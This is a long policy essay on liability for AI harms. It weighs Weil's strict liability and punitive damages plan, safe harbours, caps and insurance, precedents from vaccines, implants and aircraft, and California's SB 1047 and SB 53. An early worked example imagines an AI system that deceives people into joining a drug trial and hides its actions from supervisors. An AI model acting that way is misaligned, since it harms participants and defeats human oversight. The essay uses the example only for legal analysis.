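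Weil treats the danger from AI much as economists treat pollution, as a harm that producers impose on others. Governments can tax carbon emissions because they know roughly how much damage each ton does. They can't estimate the risk from a particular AI model well enough to tax it, but they can often trace an accident to the model that caused it, so Weil considers liability the better tool. He prefers strict liability because a negligence standard requires only established precautions, and nobody yet has established ways to make very capable AI safe. Under strict liability, developers must pay for the harm they cause whatever precautions they took, which gives them a reason to look for new ones.

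For harms too large for anyone to pay for, he would have courts award punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, deceives people into taking part and hides what it has done from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. If the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, and each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

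In this example, the payment matches the risk only if an accident like this was certain to happen. If its chance was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the court would have to multiply the award by ten to make up the difference. Weil accepts that the threat of punitive damages won't restrain developers enough if they expect few such accidents before a catastrophe. They might also find ways to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely.

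The proposal would also require considerable changes in the law. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. In the drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer paper, acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing an award on injuries that never happened, and says legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

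### The objections to Weil's plan

A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't occur. Choosing 0.2 percent rather than 0.02 percent would add $1.8 billion to the damages, and it is hard to see how expert witnesses would settle which figure is right. Weil replies that regulators also need such estimates to decide how strict to be, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a good reply to people who favour regulation, but a regulator can revise a poor estimate more easily than a company can recover from damages based on one.

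Punitive damages also work badly with vague standards. The usual theory is that if courts catch only one wrongdoer in four, they should multiply damages by four. Calfee and Craswell found that this multiplier is right only in special cases, and that where uncertainty already makes defendants too cautious, the best multiplier may be below one. The problem is less serious under strict liability, where a defendant can't escape liability by looking more careful. But Weil would also allow punitive damages in ordinary negligence cases, where the problem matters a good deal.

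Ramakrishnan considers a narrower proposal that would limit strict liability to models with abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. A model that only helps people write emails would be exempt. But he doubts that courts could draw the line consistently. A model that can attack a power grid without human help would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in complicated software would, or one that finds them only in simple software. He thinks any sensible answer would weigh the dangers against the reasons for release, as negligence law already does.

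The two also disagree about whether negligence covers the decision to release a model. Weil says it doesn't, because courts look for a precaution the developer should have taken, and not building the model doesn't count as one. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have long held people negligent for doing something that was too dangerous to do at all. He knows of no AI developer that has defended itself by saying nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. His position seems stronger for an obviously dangerous release than for one experts thought was probably safe.

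Liability of either kind can also discourage companies from looking for danger. A developer that tests for a risk and records it creates evidence that a future plaintiff could use. Strict liability only partly solves this problem, because proof that a company knew of a danger can still increase the damages. Under Weil's plan, an internal estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be especially useful to plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability can't replace rules requiring developers to investigate their models before anything goes wrong.

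### How one rule can make both mistakes

The two worked examples differ in what strict liability leaves out. With b for the developer's own benefit, c for the cost of care, p for the chance of an accident, H for the harm and A for the developer's assets, the developer releases the model when

b – c – p × min(H, A) > 0

where min(H, A) means whichever is smaller. If G is the benefit to everyone else, society should want the release when

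b + G – c – p × H > 0

For the small open developer, G is large and H is within its means, so strict liability stops a useful release. For the frontier developer, H is ten times A, so the rule may permit a harmful one. (Frontier models also benefit people who don't pay for them, but a company that sells access collects a larger share of the benefit.)

Liability can also under-deter small developers with few assets. Suppose the publisher of the open model has only $100,000 that a court could take. A 10 percent chance of an accident then has an expected cost to the publisher of $10,000. Testing would cost $50,000 and reduce that by only $4,000, so the publisher releases the model without testing under either rule. A university with buildings and an endowment would hold the same model back under strict liability. Strict liability could therefore leave open models to the publishers with the fewest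 assets.

Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, reports that the legal scholar Kevin Frazier fears that differing state liability rules would put small developers at a disadvantage. That fear is reasonable for developers with assets to protect, but liability may not sufficiently deter those with almost none.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects developers from liability if they meet set conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-supervised private bodies certify frontier developers that opt in. In return, the developers would be protected from liability for their customers' misuse of the models.

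If the small open developer could get the same safe harbour, it would know what to do before release and no longer depend on a court's idea of reasonable care. If the condition were the $50,000 of testing, it would release the model as long as the certificate cost less than $150,000. If the certificate cost $500,000, like the audit in an earlier example, the safe harbour would be useless to it. A short published checklist might serve small developers better, although it could go out of date quickly.

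Joining a voluntary scheme would save the frontier developer at most $100 million in expected liability. It might accept certification that required the $80 million precaution, but not the $300 million one, unless it also wanted the certificate to win customers. A government that wanted the $300 million precaution would have to make it compulsory.

### Caps

A cap limits the damages a court can award. For the open model under strict liability, the right cap lies in a fairly narrow range. Above $2.5 million, the developer still loses money by releasing the model. Below $1.25 million, it releases the model but skips the tests, because testing no longer saves it enough money. A legislature setting one cap for thousands of models couldn't set the right cap for each of them.

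Bankruptcy already effectively caps the frontier developer's liability at $100 billion. A legal limit of $10 billion would reduce its expected liability from $100 million to $10 million, while the expected harm would remain $1 billion.

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents and requires insurance up to the cap, while the public bears much of the risk beyond it. Weil thinks this is the wrong model for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, he argues, so they can rely on rules to prevent accidents and use liability mainly for compensation. Nobody can yet write such rules for AI, and a cap would give developers less reason to find out what works.

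### Compulsory insurance

A developer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that the buyer would never have had to pay without insurance. Weil would make insurance compulsory and require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company couldn't deploy its model unless an insurer agreed to cover the risk or the company raised enough money to cover it.

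Liability insurance could work well for a start-up with $50 million in assets and a model that might cause $1 billion in harm, since insurers could afford the loss. It works less well for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The fair premium would equal the expected harm of $1 billion, but an insurer that couldn't pay out a trillion dollars would, like the developer, be liable for more than it could pay.

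Insurance also wouldn't make the small open developer profitable under strict liability. After testing, a fair premium would be $300,000, so the developer would lose the same $150,000 as before. Under negligence, an insurer would need to cover only mistaken verdicts and legal costs. If 10 percent of verdicts were mistaken and defending a lawsuit cost $1 million, the premium would be about $90,000, leaving the developer a profit of $60,000.

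Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that minimum asset requirements can keep people with few assets out of activities they ought to pursue. He also finds that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they can't. An insurer could examine an open model and its test results before release, but it couldn't observe what people did with their copies. It might therefore charge every open developer a premium based on the most harmful uses.

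### Liability that follows control

Another option is to make each party liable for the part of the risk it controls. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it after release. A developer that releases an open model controls only the training, the tests, the instructions and the decision to publish. Whoever fine-tunes the model controls the changes, and whoever builds a product with it controls how people use that product.

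Suppose that, after testing, $200,000 of the open model's $300,000 expected harm comes from other people's modifications. If those people were liable for that share, the original developer would be responsible for only $100,000 and would make $50,000 by releasing the model, even under strict liability and without a subsidy. The people who modified it would also have a reason to be careful, which they wouldn't have if the original developer paid for everything.

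Some people in the AI industry would go further. Ramakrishnan cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who argues that only specific applications should give rise to liability, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse. Such a rule would leave victims with nobody to recover damages from when the person who modified a model was anonymous or had no money. It could also reward developers for giving up control, since they would escape responsibility for a dangerous model by publishing its weights but not by keeping them on their own servers.

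Courts could avoid this by treating publication as a decision the developer fully controlled. They would then ask what the developer knew at release, or could have learned through reasonable testing, about how others might use or change the model. In the small-model example, $50,000 of testing might be a full defense. A developer would need a much better reason to publish a model that could help someone attack a power grid, since it could never take the model back.

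## What did liability do to innovation in other industries?

The open-model developer in the last section withheld a useful product because it would have had to pay for accidents. Something similar happened in the United States with a childhood vaccine, raw materials for medical implants and, more debatably, small aircraft. Congress eventually limited liability in all three industries, so researchers can also study what happened afterward. Other studies have found that liability encouraged innovation, mostly where the sums were smaller or where the people at risk of being sued could buy something safer.

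### Childhood vaccines

The DTP vaccine protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Its makers faced nine product-liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Parents blamed the vaccine for disabilities and developmental delays. The US health department, HHS, now says that the vaccine could cause fevers that led to seizures, and that these seizures led many people to believe wrongly that it caused neurological problems.

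Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, put its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984 there were shortages. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes a lower ratio from the time, with plaintiffs in 1984 claiming $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's sales at $2.80 a dose. Courts rarely award everything plaintiffs claim, so both ratios probably overstate what the companies would have paid. But a manufacturer has to set its price, or decide to leave, before it knows the verdicts. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that Lederle was charging $11.40 a dose by 1986.

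Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) argued that judges are badly placed to assess a product's design because they see the injured plaintiff in front of them and have trouble giving enough weight to everyone who would lose out if the product changed.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most of these cases out of the ordinary courts. An injured person files a claim against the health secretary instead of the manufacturer, and a court official normally has 240 days to decide it. A table lists the recognised injuries for each vaccine and how soon they should appear. If the injury matches the table, the government has to pay unless it proves that something else caused the injury. Claimants with other injuries must prove that the vaccine caused them, but no claimant has to show that the vaccine was defective.

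A tax on each dose pays for the awards. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that from 1988 the tax was $4.56 for DTP and $0.06 for the children's vaccine without the pertussis component. By 2011 the scheme had awarded more than $1.8 billion in nearly 2,500 cases, according to Insurance Journal (2011), an average of over $700,000 each.

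Claimants who reject the result can still sue the manufacturer. But the act rules out liability for unavoidable side effects of a properly made vaccine with proper warnings. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court held, with two justices dissenting, that this bars any claim that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Manufacturers remain liable for badly made batches and, in some circumstances, for poor warnings.

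Lederle later cut its price to $5.41 a dose. With the tax, a dose cost $9.97, 13 percent below the peak but still far above the 1984 price. The company attributed the cut to the compensation scheme and the fall in lawsuits, though it had an interest in keeping the scheme.

The act's effect on new vaccines is less clear. Kim and colleagues used data from 1980 to 1995 to compare four vaccines that the act protected with others that it didn't. Output of each protected vaccine rose by about 4 million doses a year relative to the rest, mostly from the third year onwards. They found no clear effect on the number of clinical trials, their measure of new development. When Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying for certain vaccines, output rose by as much as 20 million doses a year and manufacturers ran about three more trials for each vaccine. So the liability law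 seems to have kept existing vaccines in production but done less than guaranteed buyers to bring in new ones. With only four protected vaccines, though, anything else that raised demand for one of them after 1988 could distort the result.

The evidence on prices conflicts. Kim and colleagues found no clear effect, whereas Philipson, Sun and Goldman, in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, found that the scheme lowered prices without affecting safety. They attribute this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it. If the FDA already requires more safety than the fear of lawsuits would produce, liability raises the price without improving safety.

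### Medical implants

The implant case began with a jaw joint replacement. Vitek sold the leading version, which the FDA had approved in 1983. Surgeons later found that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, so DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but that took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

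Other suppliers were also being sued over silicone breast implants. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Implants brought in only a tiny fraction of what suppliers earned from industries such as cars and textiles, so they lost little by leaving.

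Galasso and Luo sorted American medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995 into about 2,700 narrow technical categories. They left out jaw and breast implants and compared categories made up mostly of other implants with the rest, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. After 1990, each implant category averaged about 0.98 patents a year, 36 percent fewer than the 1.54 expected if implants had kept pace with other devices. Applications to the FDA for the highest-risk implants also fell, by about half on Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate.

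Galasso and Luo checked whether patients or inventors had lost faith in implants after the scandals. The number of implant operations didn't fall noticeably relative to other operations. American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which sold into the same market under the same liability law but could more easily buy materials abroad. This is good evidence that the loss of suppliers mattered, but that loss may not explain the whole fall in implant patents, which began in 1990, before some of the largest suppliers had left.

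The fall affected firms of every size and patents of every quality, so it didn't just eliminate poor ideas. Galasso and Luo value the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year at least, but call the calculation illustrative. The estimate doesn't fully count the benefit of any product failures that the lawsuits prevented, and nobody can know how many of the missing implants would have failed as Vitek's did.

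In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It lets a supplier of raw materials or components get out of a lawsuit early if the material itself wasn't defective and the supplier had no part in designing, testing or producing the implant. The implant's manufacturer remains liable. Four or five years after the act passed, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to patenting of other devices. Implant makers had meanwhile found other suppliers and offered them stronger guarantees, so the act may explain only part of the recovery. Patenting never rose above its old level to make up for the shortfall, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost and not just delayed.

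### How a plastics supplier resembles an open-model developer

DuPont made a general-purpose material, sold it cheaply to many industries and had no special knowledge of what each customer did with it. Its disclaimers told implant makers to rely on their own medical judgement, and the common law already gave suppliers some protection, but DuPont still faced ten years of litigation. The developer of a general-purpose open model would be in much the same position if a start-up built a medical tool on the model, the tool injured patients and the start-up went bankrupt.

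Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show why a supplier leaves. Suppose the most that any implant maker would pay for a unit of material is 1, demand at price p is 1 – p, and each unit costs nothing to make but brings an expected liability of l. The supplier's profit from implants is

(p – l) × (1 – p)

which is highest at p = (1 + l)/2. With no liability, the supplier charges 0.50 and sells 0.50 units. At l = 0.5 it charges 0.75 and sells half as much. At l = 1 it sells nothing, and lives off its other customers. That also explains why Galasso and Luo found no fall in patents on the polymers themselves, even at DuPont. The harm to innovation appeared among the suppliers' customers.

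The developer of a free model can't cover liability costs by raising its price, so it will withdraw once the expected liability for each user exceeds what it gains from that user in reputation, research or consulting work. This could happen at a much lower level of liability than the level that drove out DuPont.

Galasso and Luo expect the same pattern where harms are hard to predict and many of the firms building on the supplier's product are small enough to go bankrupt. They name artificial intelligence and robotics as likely examples. But an open model differs from a polymer in several relevant ways.

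An implant maker needs new material for every device, so it had to find another supplier when DuPont stopped selling. A start-up that has downloaded a model can keep using it for years after the developer stops publishing. Lawsuits against open-model developers would therefore do little immediate damage to existing products, but those products would later fall behind newer closed models. American start-ups could also switch to open models from China or Europe. Foreign polymer makers were wary of selling to American implant companies, but a foreign model developer doesn't have to agree to each download. Liability might then mostly change which country's models people build on.

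DuPont could also refuse to supply makers of permanent implants and keep selling to its other customers. The developer of an open model can only forbid medical use in the licence, though a court might take that ban into account.

AI developers have more influence over the finished product than DuPont had, because they can test how a model answers medical questions and train it to refuse some of them. A model that readily gives dangerous advice is arguably closer to a defective material than to a sound one that someone has misused. People can also use a model directly to do harm, for example by making sexual images, so there may be no manufacturer between the developer and the user for the victim to sue. The 1998 act worked partly because victims nearly always had a manufacturer to sue, even if it sometimes had no money.

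Finally, DuPont was rich and had other markets to sell to. Meta is in a similar position, since its income doesn't depend on open models. A university that publishes a model may have no income from AI, so leaving the risky market could mean not publishing models.

### Small aircraft

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994, a decline they blamed on lawsuits. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, cites an industry study in which claims and legal costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The three main makers of single-engine aircraft said in 1987 that liability was costing them $70,000 to $100,000 per aircraft built. At the time, people could sue a manufacturer over an aircraft of any age.

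Much of the cost in the manufacturers' figure for each new aircraft came from accidents in aircraft sold long before. The industry shipped about 2,500 aircraft in 1985, according to the aviation news service AIN (2024). Spread over that number, $210 million is $84,000 each, well within the manufacturers' range. Spread over 18,000 aircraft, it would have been less than $12,000, so the fall in production had itself pushed the figure up. A company can't escape lawsuits over its old aircraft by ceasing to build new ones, so the liability that should matter when it decides whether to keep building is the future liability each new aircraft will add. The manufacturers' figure doesn't isolate that amount.

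People had many other reasons to stop buying new aircraft. The economy was in recession in the early 1980s and again in 1990–91, fuel and maintenance became more expensive, and Congress repealed a tax credit that had helped businesses buy aircraft. Manufacturers had sold so many aircraft in the 1970s, with useful lives of 30 years or more, that buyers could choose from a large stock of used ones, and new models offered few advances over them. The average price of a new single-engine aircraft more than doubled between 1975 and 1990, after adjusting for inflation. The experts GAO consulted considered this increase the biggest cause of the decline. Liability contributed to it, but GAO doesn't estimate how much.

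The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred lawsuits against an aircraft's manufacturer over accidents that happened more than 18 years after the aircraft was delivered. Any new part started its own 18-year period. AVweb's *GARA* lists the exceptions, including cases where the manufacturer knowingly concealed information from the aviation regulator and claims over harm to people who weren't aboard the aircraft.

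Aircraft shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engine aircraft in the 1980s, reopened its single-engine production lines in 1996. One large manufacturer told GAO that it had about 80 open lawsuits, down from around 900 in the early 1980s. The industry's trade association reported that investment in research and development had risen by more than 150 percent.

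GAO's experts rated the act as the main cause of the recovery, but there were only six of them, and three came from industry associations. The economy was also booming, and businesses had started buying shares in aircraft instead of whole ones. Congress had hoped that lower liability costs would let manufacturers charge less, but prices kept rising, by 25 percent after inflation between 1994 and 1999. Even in 2000, shipments were only about 16 percent of the 1978 figure. If liability had caused most of the collapse, the recovery would probably have been bigger, unless buyers had lost the habit of flying by then. The act applied to the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected group of manufacturers for comparison. AVweb also reports that the act shifted a considerable share of the liability to others in the industry.

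### Where liability encouraged innovation

The three industries attracted attention because something had gone badly wrong in them. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) covers large American manufacturers more generally, comparing what they paid for liability insurance in the 1980s with what they spent on research. At low to moderate liability costs, firms with higher costs did more research and introduced more new products. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. For the average firm in the sample, liability was associated with 15 percent more research spending relative to the firm's size.

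One explanation is that firms were designing safer products to avoid lawsuits. This fits the study's other finding that the link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing methods. But the study compared firms in a single period, and the cause could run the other way, since a firm that launches many new products may have to pay more for insurance. The sample also leaves out small firms, which are the focus of the dispute over AI.

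Galasso and Luo had found something similar before their work on implants. Between 1985 and 2005, a number of American states capped the damages that patients could win for pain and suffering, mostly in malpractice cases against doctors. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), they found that inventors in states with caps took out about 14 percent fewer patents on medical instruments. In a Cato Institute summary, they explain that doctors who fear lawsuits have good reason to buy devices that make mistakes less likely. Caps reduce that fear, so inventors of safer devices have fewer customers.

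The effect was strongest in the fields where patients sue most often, as the explanation would predict. It didn't appear among the very best or very worst inventions. The study concerns the liability of people who use devices, so it doesn't show that suing device makers encourages invention. The closest parallel in AI is a hospital that is liable for misdiagnoses and so pays more for a well-tested model.

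When patients sue the makers directly, the effect on new products looks negative but limited. Galasso and Luo's most recent study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, follows leading medical-device firms. After a lawsuit, the defendant and its competitors introduced fewer new products in the same category, but not in other categories, and they didn't take out fewer patents. In the implant case, the effect spread much further because many different devices depended on the same few suppliers.

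### What separates the two outcomes, and where AI fits

Liability drove companies out of a market when it was enormous compared with what they earned from the product. DuPont spent over $40 million defending itself against lawsuits over a few thousand dollars of sales, and the claims against DTP vaccine makers were many times the size of the market. The firms Viscusi and Moore studied mostly faced costs they could absorb. A frontier company that sells access to its models is more like those firms, at least for ordinary accidents. The publisher of a free model is more like DuPont, because a single lawsuit could cost it more than it ever earned from the model.

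The effect of liability also depended on whether the defendant could reduce the danger. Doctors could buy better instruments, but DuPont couldn't redesign Vitek's implant and Cessna couldn't rebuild an aircraft it had sold decades earlier. A company that hosts its own model is more like the doctors, because it can keep correcting the model after release. For the developer of an open model, liability for dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed should improve the model, while liability for everything strangers later do with it is more likely to keep it off the market. A time limit like the 18-year one for aircraft would reduce that later liability, but it would have to be far shorter to make much difference to an AI developer.

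The three laws are limited precedents for shielding AI developers because each left another safeguard in place. Vaccines still needed FDA approval after 1986, aircraft still needed the aviation regulator's approval after 1994, and implant makers stayed liable after 1998. Most small AI models go through no regulatory approval, so a similar shield could remove the main legal reason to test them. The vaccine scheme would be especially hard to imitate for open models because nobody could collect a tax on every free copy.

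## How have AI liability proposals treated small and open developers?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue the developers of the largest AI models if they failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Start-up investors and open-source groups had campaigned hard against the bill, although its author, Senator Scott Wiener, maintained that it didn't cover start-ups. Legislators rewrote the bill several times between April and August, and many of the best-known objections are to wording they later removed.

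### Which developers SB 1047 covered

The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model with enough training compute to be likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. That second test would have reached smaller developers as training methods improved. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed to match such a model falls to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure for the larger Apertus model, after

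log(10^26 / (6.3 × 10^24)) / log(3) ≈ 2.5 years

By about the start of 2027, the law could have applied to a university whose model was no larger than one the Swiss group has already trained.

In June the California Legislature dropped this test and added a condition that the compute must also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, told the two investment firms that he had wanted to avoid accidentally covering start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), or a16z, replied that the $100 million line was "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups had raised more than that. But the new condition counted only the compute for one model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay for staff and failed experiments. A start-up that spent that much on a single training run would have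 been covered, but it is hard to call such a company small.

The dollar line would also have become more lenient as chips got cheaper. By the rough estimate used earlier, a 10^26 run costs about $140 million, so a 30 percent fall in prices would put it below the line. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* called this nonsensical, since a competitor could train an equivalent model six months later and face no regulation. The letter also warned that regulators would have a reason to inspect the accounts of companies below the line to check that they qualified for the exemption. The exemption wouldn't remove that burden on smaller developers.

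In the final text, someone who fine-tuned another developer's model took on duties only if the original was itself a covered model and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The June version had set the compute threshold at 25 percent of the original model's compute. Andreessen Horowitz cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B) as a sign that start-ups would soon be caught. Their developers had trained these models from scratch, so the fine-tuning threshold did not apply to them.

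From 2027, a state agency could have changed both compute thresholds every year, but not the dollar thresholds. However low it set the compute thresholds, nobody could have become a developer under the law by spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, stressed this as a permanent protection for open-source developers in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

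### What reasonable care required

The developer of a covered model had to publish a safety protocol, test the model before release and hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from biological weapons and other such weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by a poorly supervised model, and any comparably grave harm. The developer couldn't release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

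Earlier versions of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which critics found vague. The August amendments replaced this with reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases. The final text passed by the California Legislature also listed factors for courts to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those for similarly powerful models. These factors would have made the standard somewhat more predictable, although none was decisive.

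Only the attorney general could sue over these duties. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $140 million, those caps would be $14 million and $42 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which could have far exceeded these penalties after a catastrophe.

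Supporters tended to describe this liability as narrower than it was. Wiener wrote in July that the state could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, by Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, likewise listed a critical harm among the conditions for damages. But the final text allowed penalties for a violation that injured one person, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety even if no one had been hurt. According to Calvin, the liability was broader still before it was narrowed in August, so Wiener's description of the July bill seems to have been wrong.

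Wiener's stronger argument was that people can already sue the developer of a model of any size under ordinary tort law. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between developers and users usually limit such claims for purely financial losses. Those contracts help a developer against its customers, but not against injured people who never signed one. Such people could sue a university over its 8-billion-parameter model before SB 1047, and that would not have changed if Newsom had signed the bill.

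### Copies the developer doesn't control

Open-weight developers worried most about the bill's "full shutdown" requirement. The April version defined a shutdown as halting a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the possession of "a person", without specifying which person. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected that developers cannot control a model once someone else has downloaded it. In June, legislators limited the requirement to machines belonging to the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, and excluded copies obtained under a standard public licence.

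The definition still had a flaw. Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the July version limited the shutdown of derivatives to those the developer controlled, but set no such limit for the original model. The California Legislature fixed this in the final text by applying the limit to both.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, warned in a letter that no entrepreneur would build on a model its developer could switch off (House Science Committee Democrats, 7 August 2024). Under the final text, a start-up with its own downloaded copy would not have faced this risk. A start-up that relies on a hosted model already faces it, since the provider can close its account.

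The bill's treatment of derivatives was a more lasting problem for open models. A developer's duty of care would have extended to copies of its model, whether or not someone had changed them or combined them with other software. If Meta had published a covered model, it would have had to take reasonable care that other people's versions didn't cause a catastrophe, even if those people had removed the safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a Meta executive who called the obligations on open-source providers "unrealistic". The bill would also have voided any licence term that shifted this liability to users, so the disclaimers common in open licences would not have protected developers.

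The developer wasn't responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or for harm to which its model hadn't materially contributed. Read literally, the final definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap fine-tuning that people use to remove safeguards. The omission was probably a mistake, since Calvin discusses such modified models as if the bill covered them.

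Russell and colleagues thought developers were right to hesitate before publishing weights that they could never take back. They argued that liability could make a release not worthwhile only if the developer itself thought the catastrophic risk was too high. But a developer may also hold back because it collects little of a model's benefit or expects courts to misjudge its care, as the earlier worked examples showed. Their argument is more convincing for harms on the scale that SB 1047 addressed, where one bad release could outweigh the benefits of a great many good ones.

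The bill at first required developers to submit a certificate under penalty of perjury. A letter organised by Y Combinator, quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, made the widely repeated claim that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake about a model's risks wouldn't have qualified. Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument, that executives would have to swear to vague estimates and their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

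The main claims compare with the final text as follows:

| Critics' claim | Version they addressed | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown would reach every copy of an open model | Spring | Only copies the developer controls |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | June | No perjury clause and no new criminal liability |
| Anyone who modifies a covered model comes under the law | July | Only fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing over $10 million |
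| The original developer is liable for others' misuse | July | Partly true: it had to take reasonable care over copies and derivatives |

Small developers who trained their own models faced little direct risk from any version of the bill after June, but an indirect risk remained. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports opponents' fear that companies like Meta would stop publishing their large models, leaving start-ups that couldn't afford to train their own with nothing to build on. Mozilla sent a letter of concern with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit group that develops open models.

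### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected size as the test for which models to regulate. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks.

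Wiener's reply appears in Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). He complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) attacked the alternative of regulating uses. He argued that once developers build a dangerous system, nobody can enforce legal limits on how people use it, let alone limits on the system itself.

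If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, as Newsom argued, the natural remedy is to add a rule for small models, which his veto didn't do. His point about how models are used is a good reason to regulate hiring tools and medical systems, but rules of that kind wouldn't cover a model that helps someone attack a power grid, because that isn't a regulated use.

The first objection has become stronger since then. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so SB 1047's original threshold would have missed them. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million condition, which had reassured start-ups, would have remained. At about $14 million per 10^25 FLOP, a model would still have needed about 7 × 10^25 FLOP to be covered, so the state could not have extended the rules to models trained with much less compute.

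A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. In September 2026 he ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### What SB 53 left out

SB 53 kept the threshold and dropped most of the liability. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. The interview article *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* suggests that the new bill was more popular partly because it relied on disclosure. (The article also describes SB 1047 as making companies liable for any harm their models caused, which is much broader than what the legislature passed.)

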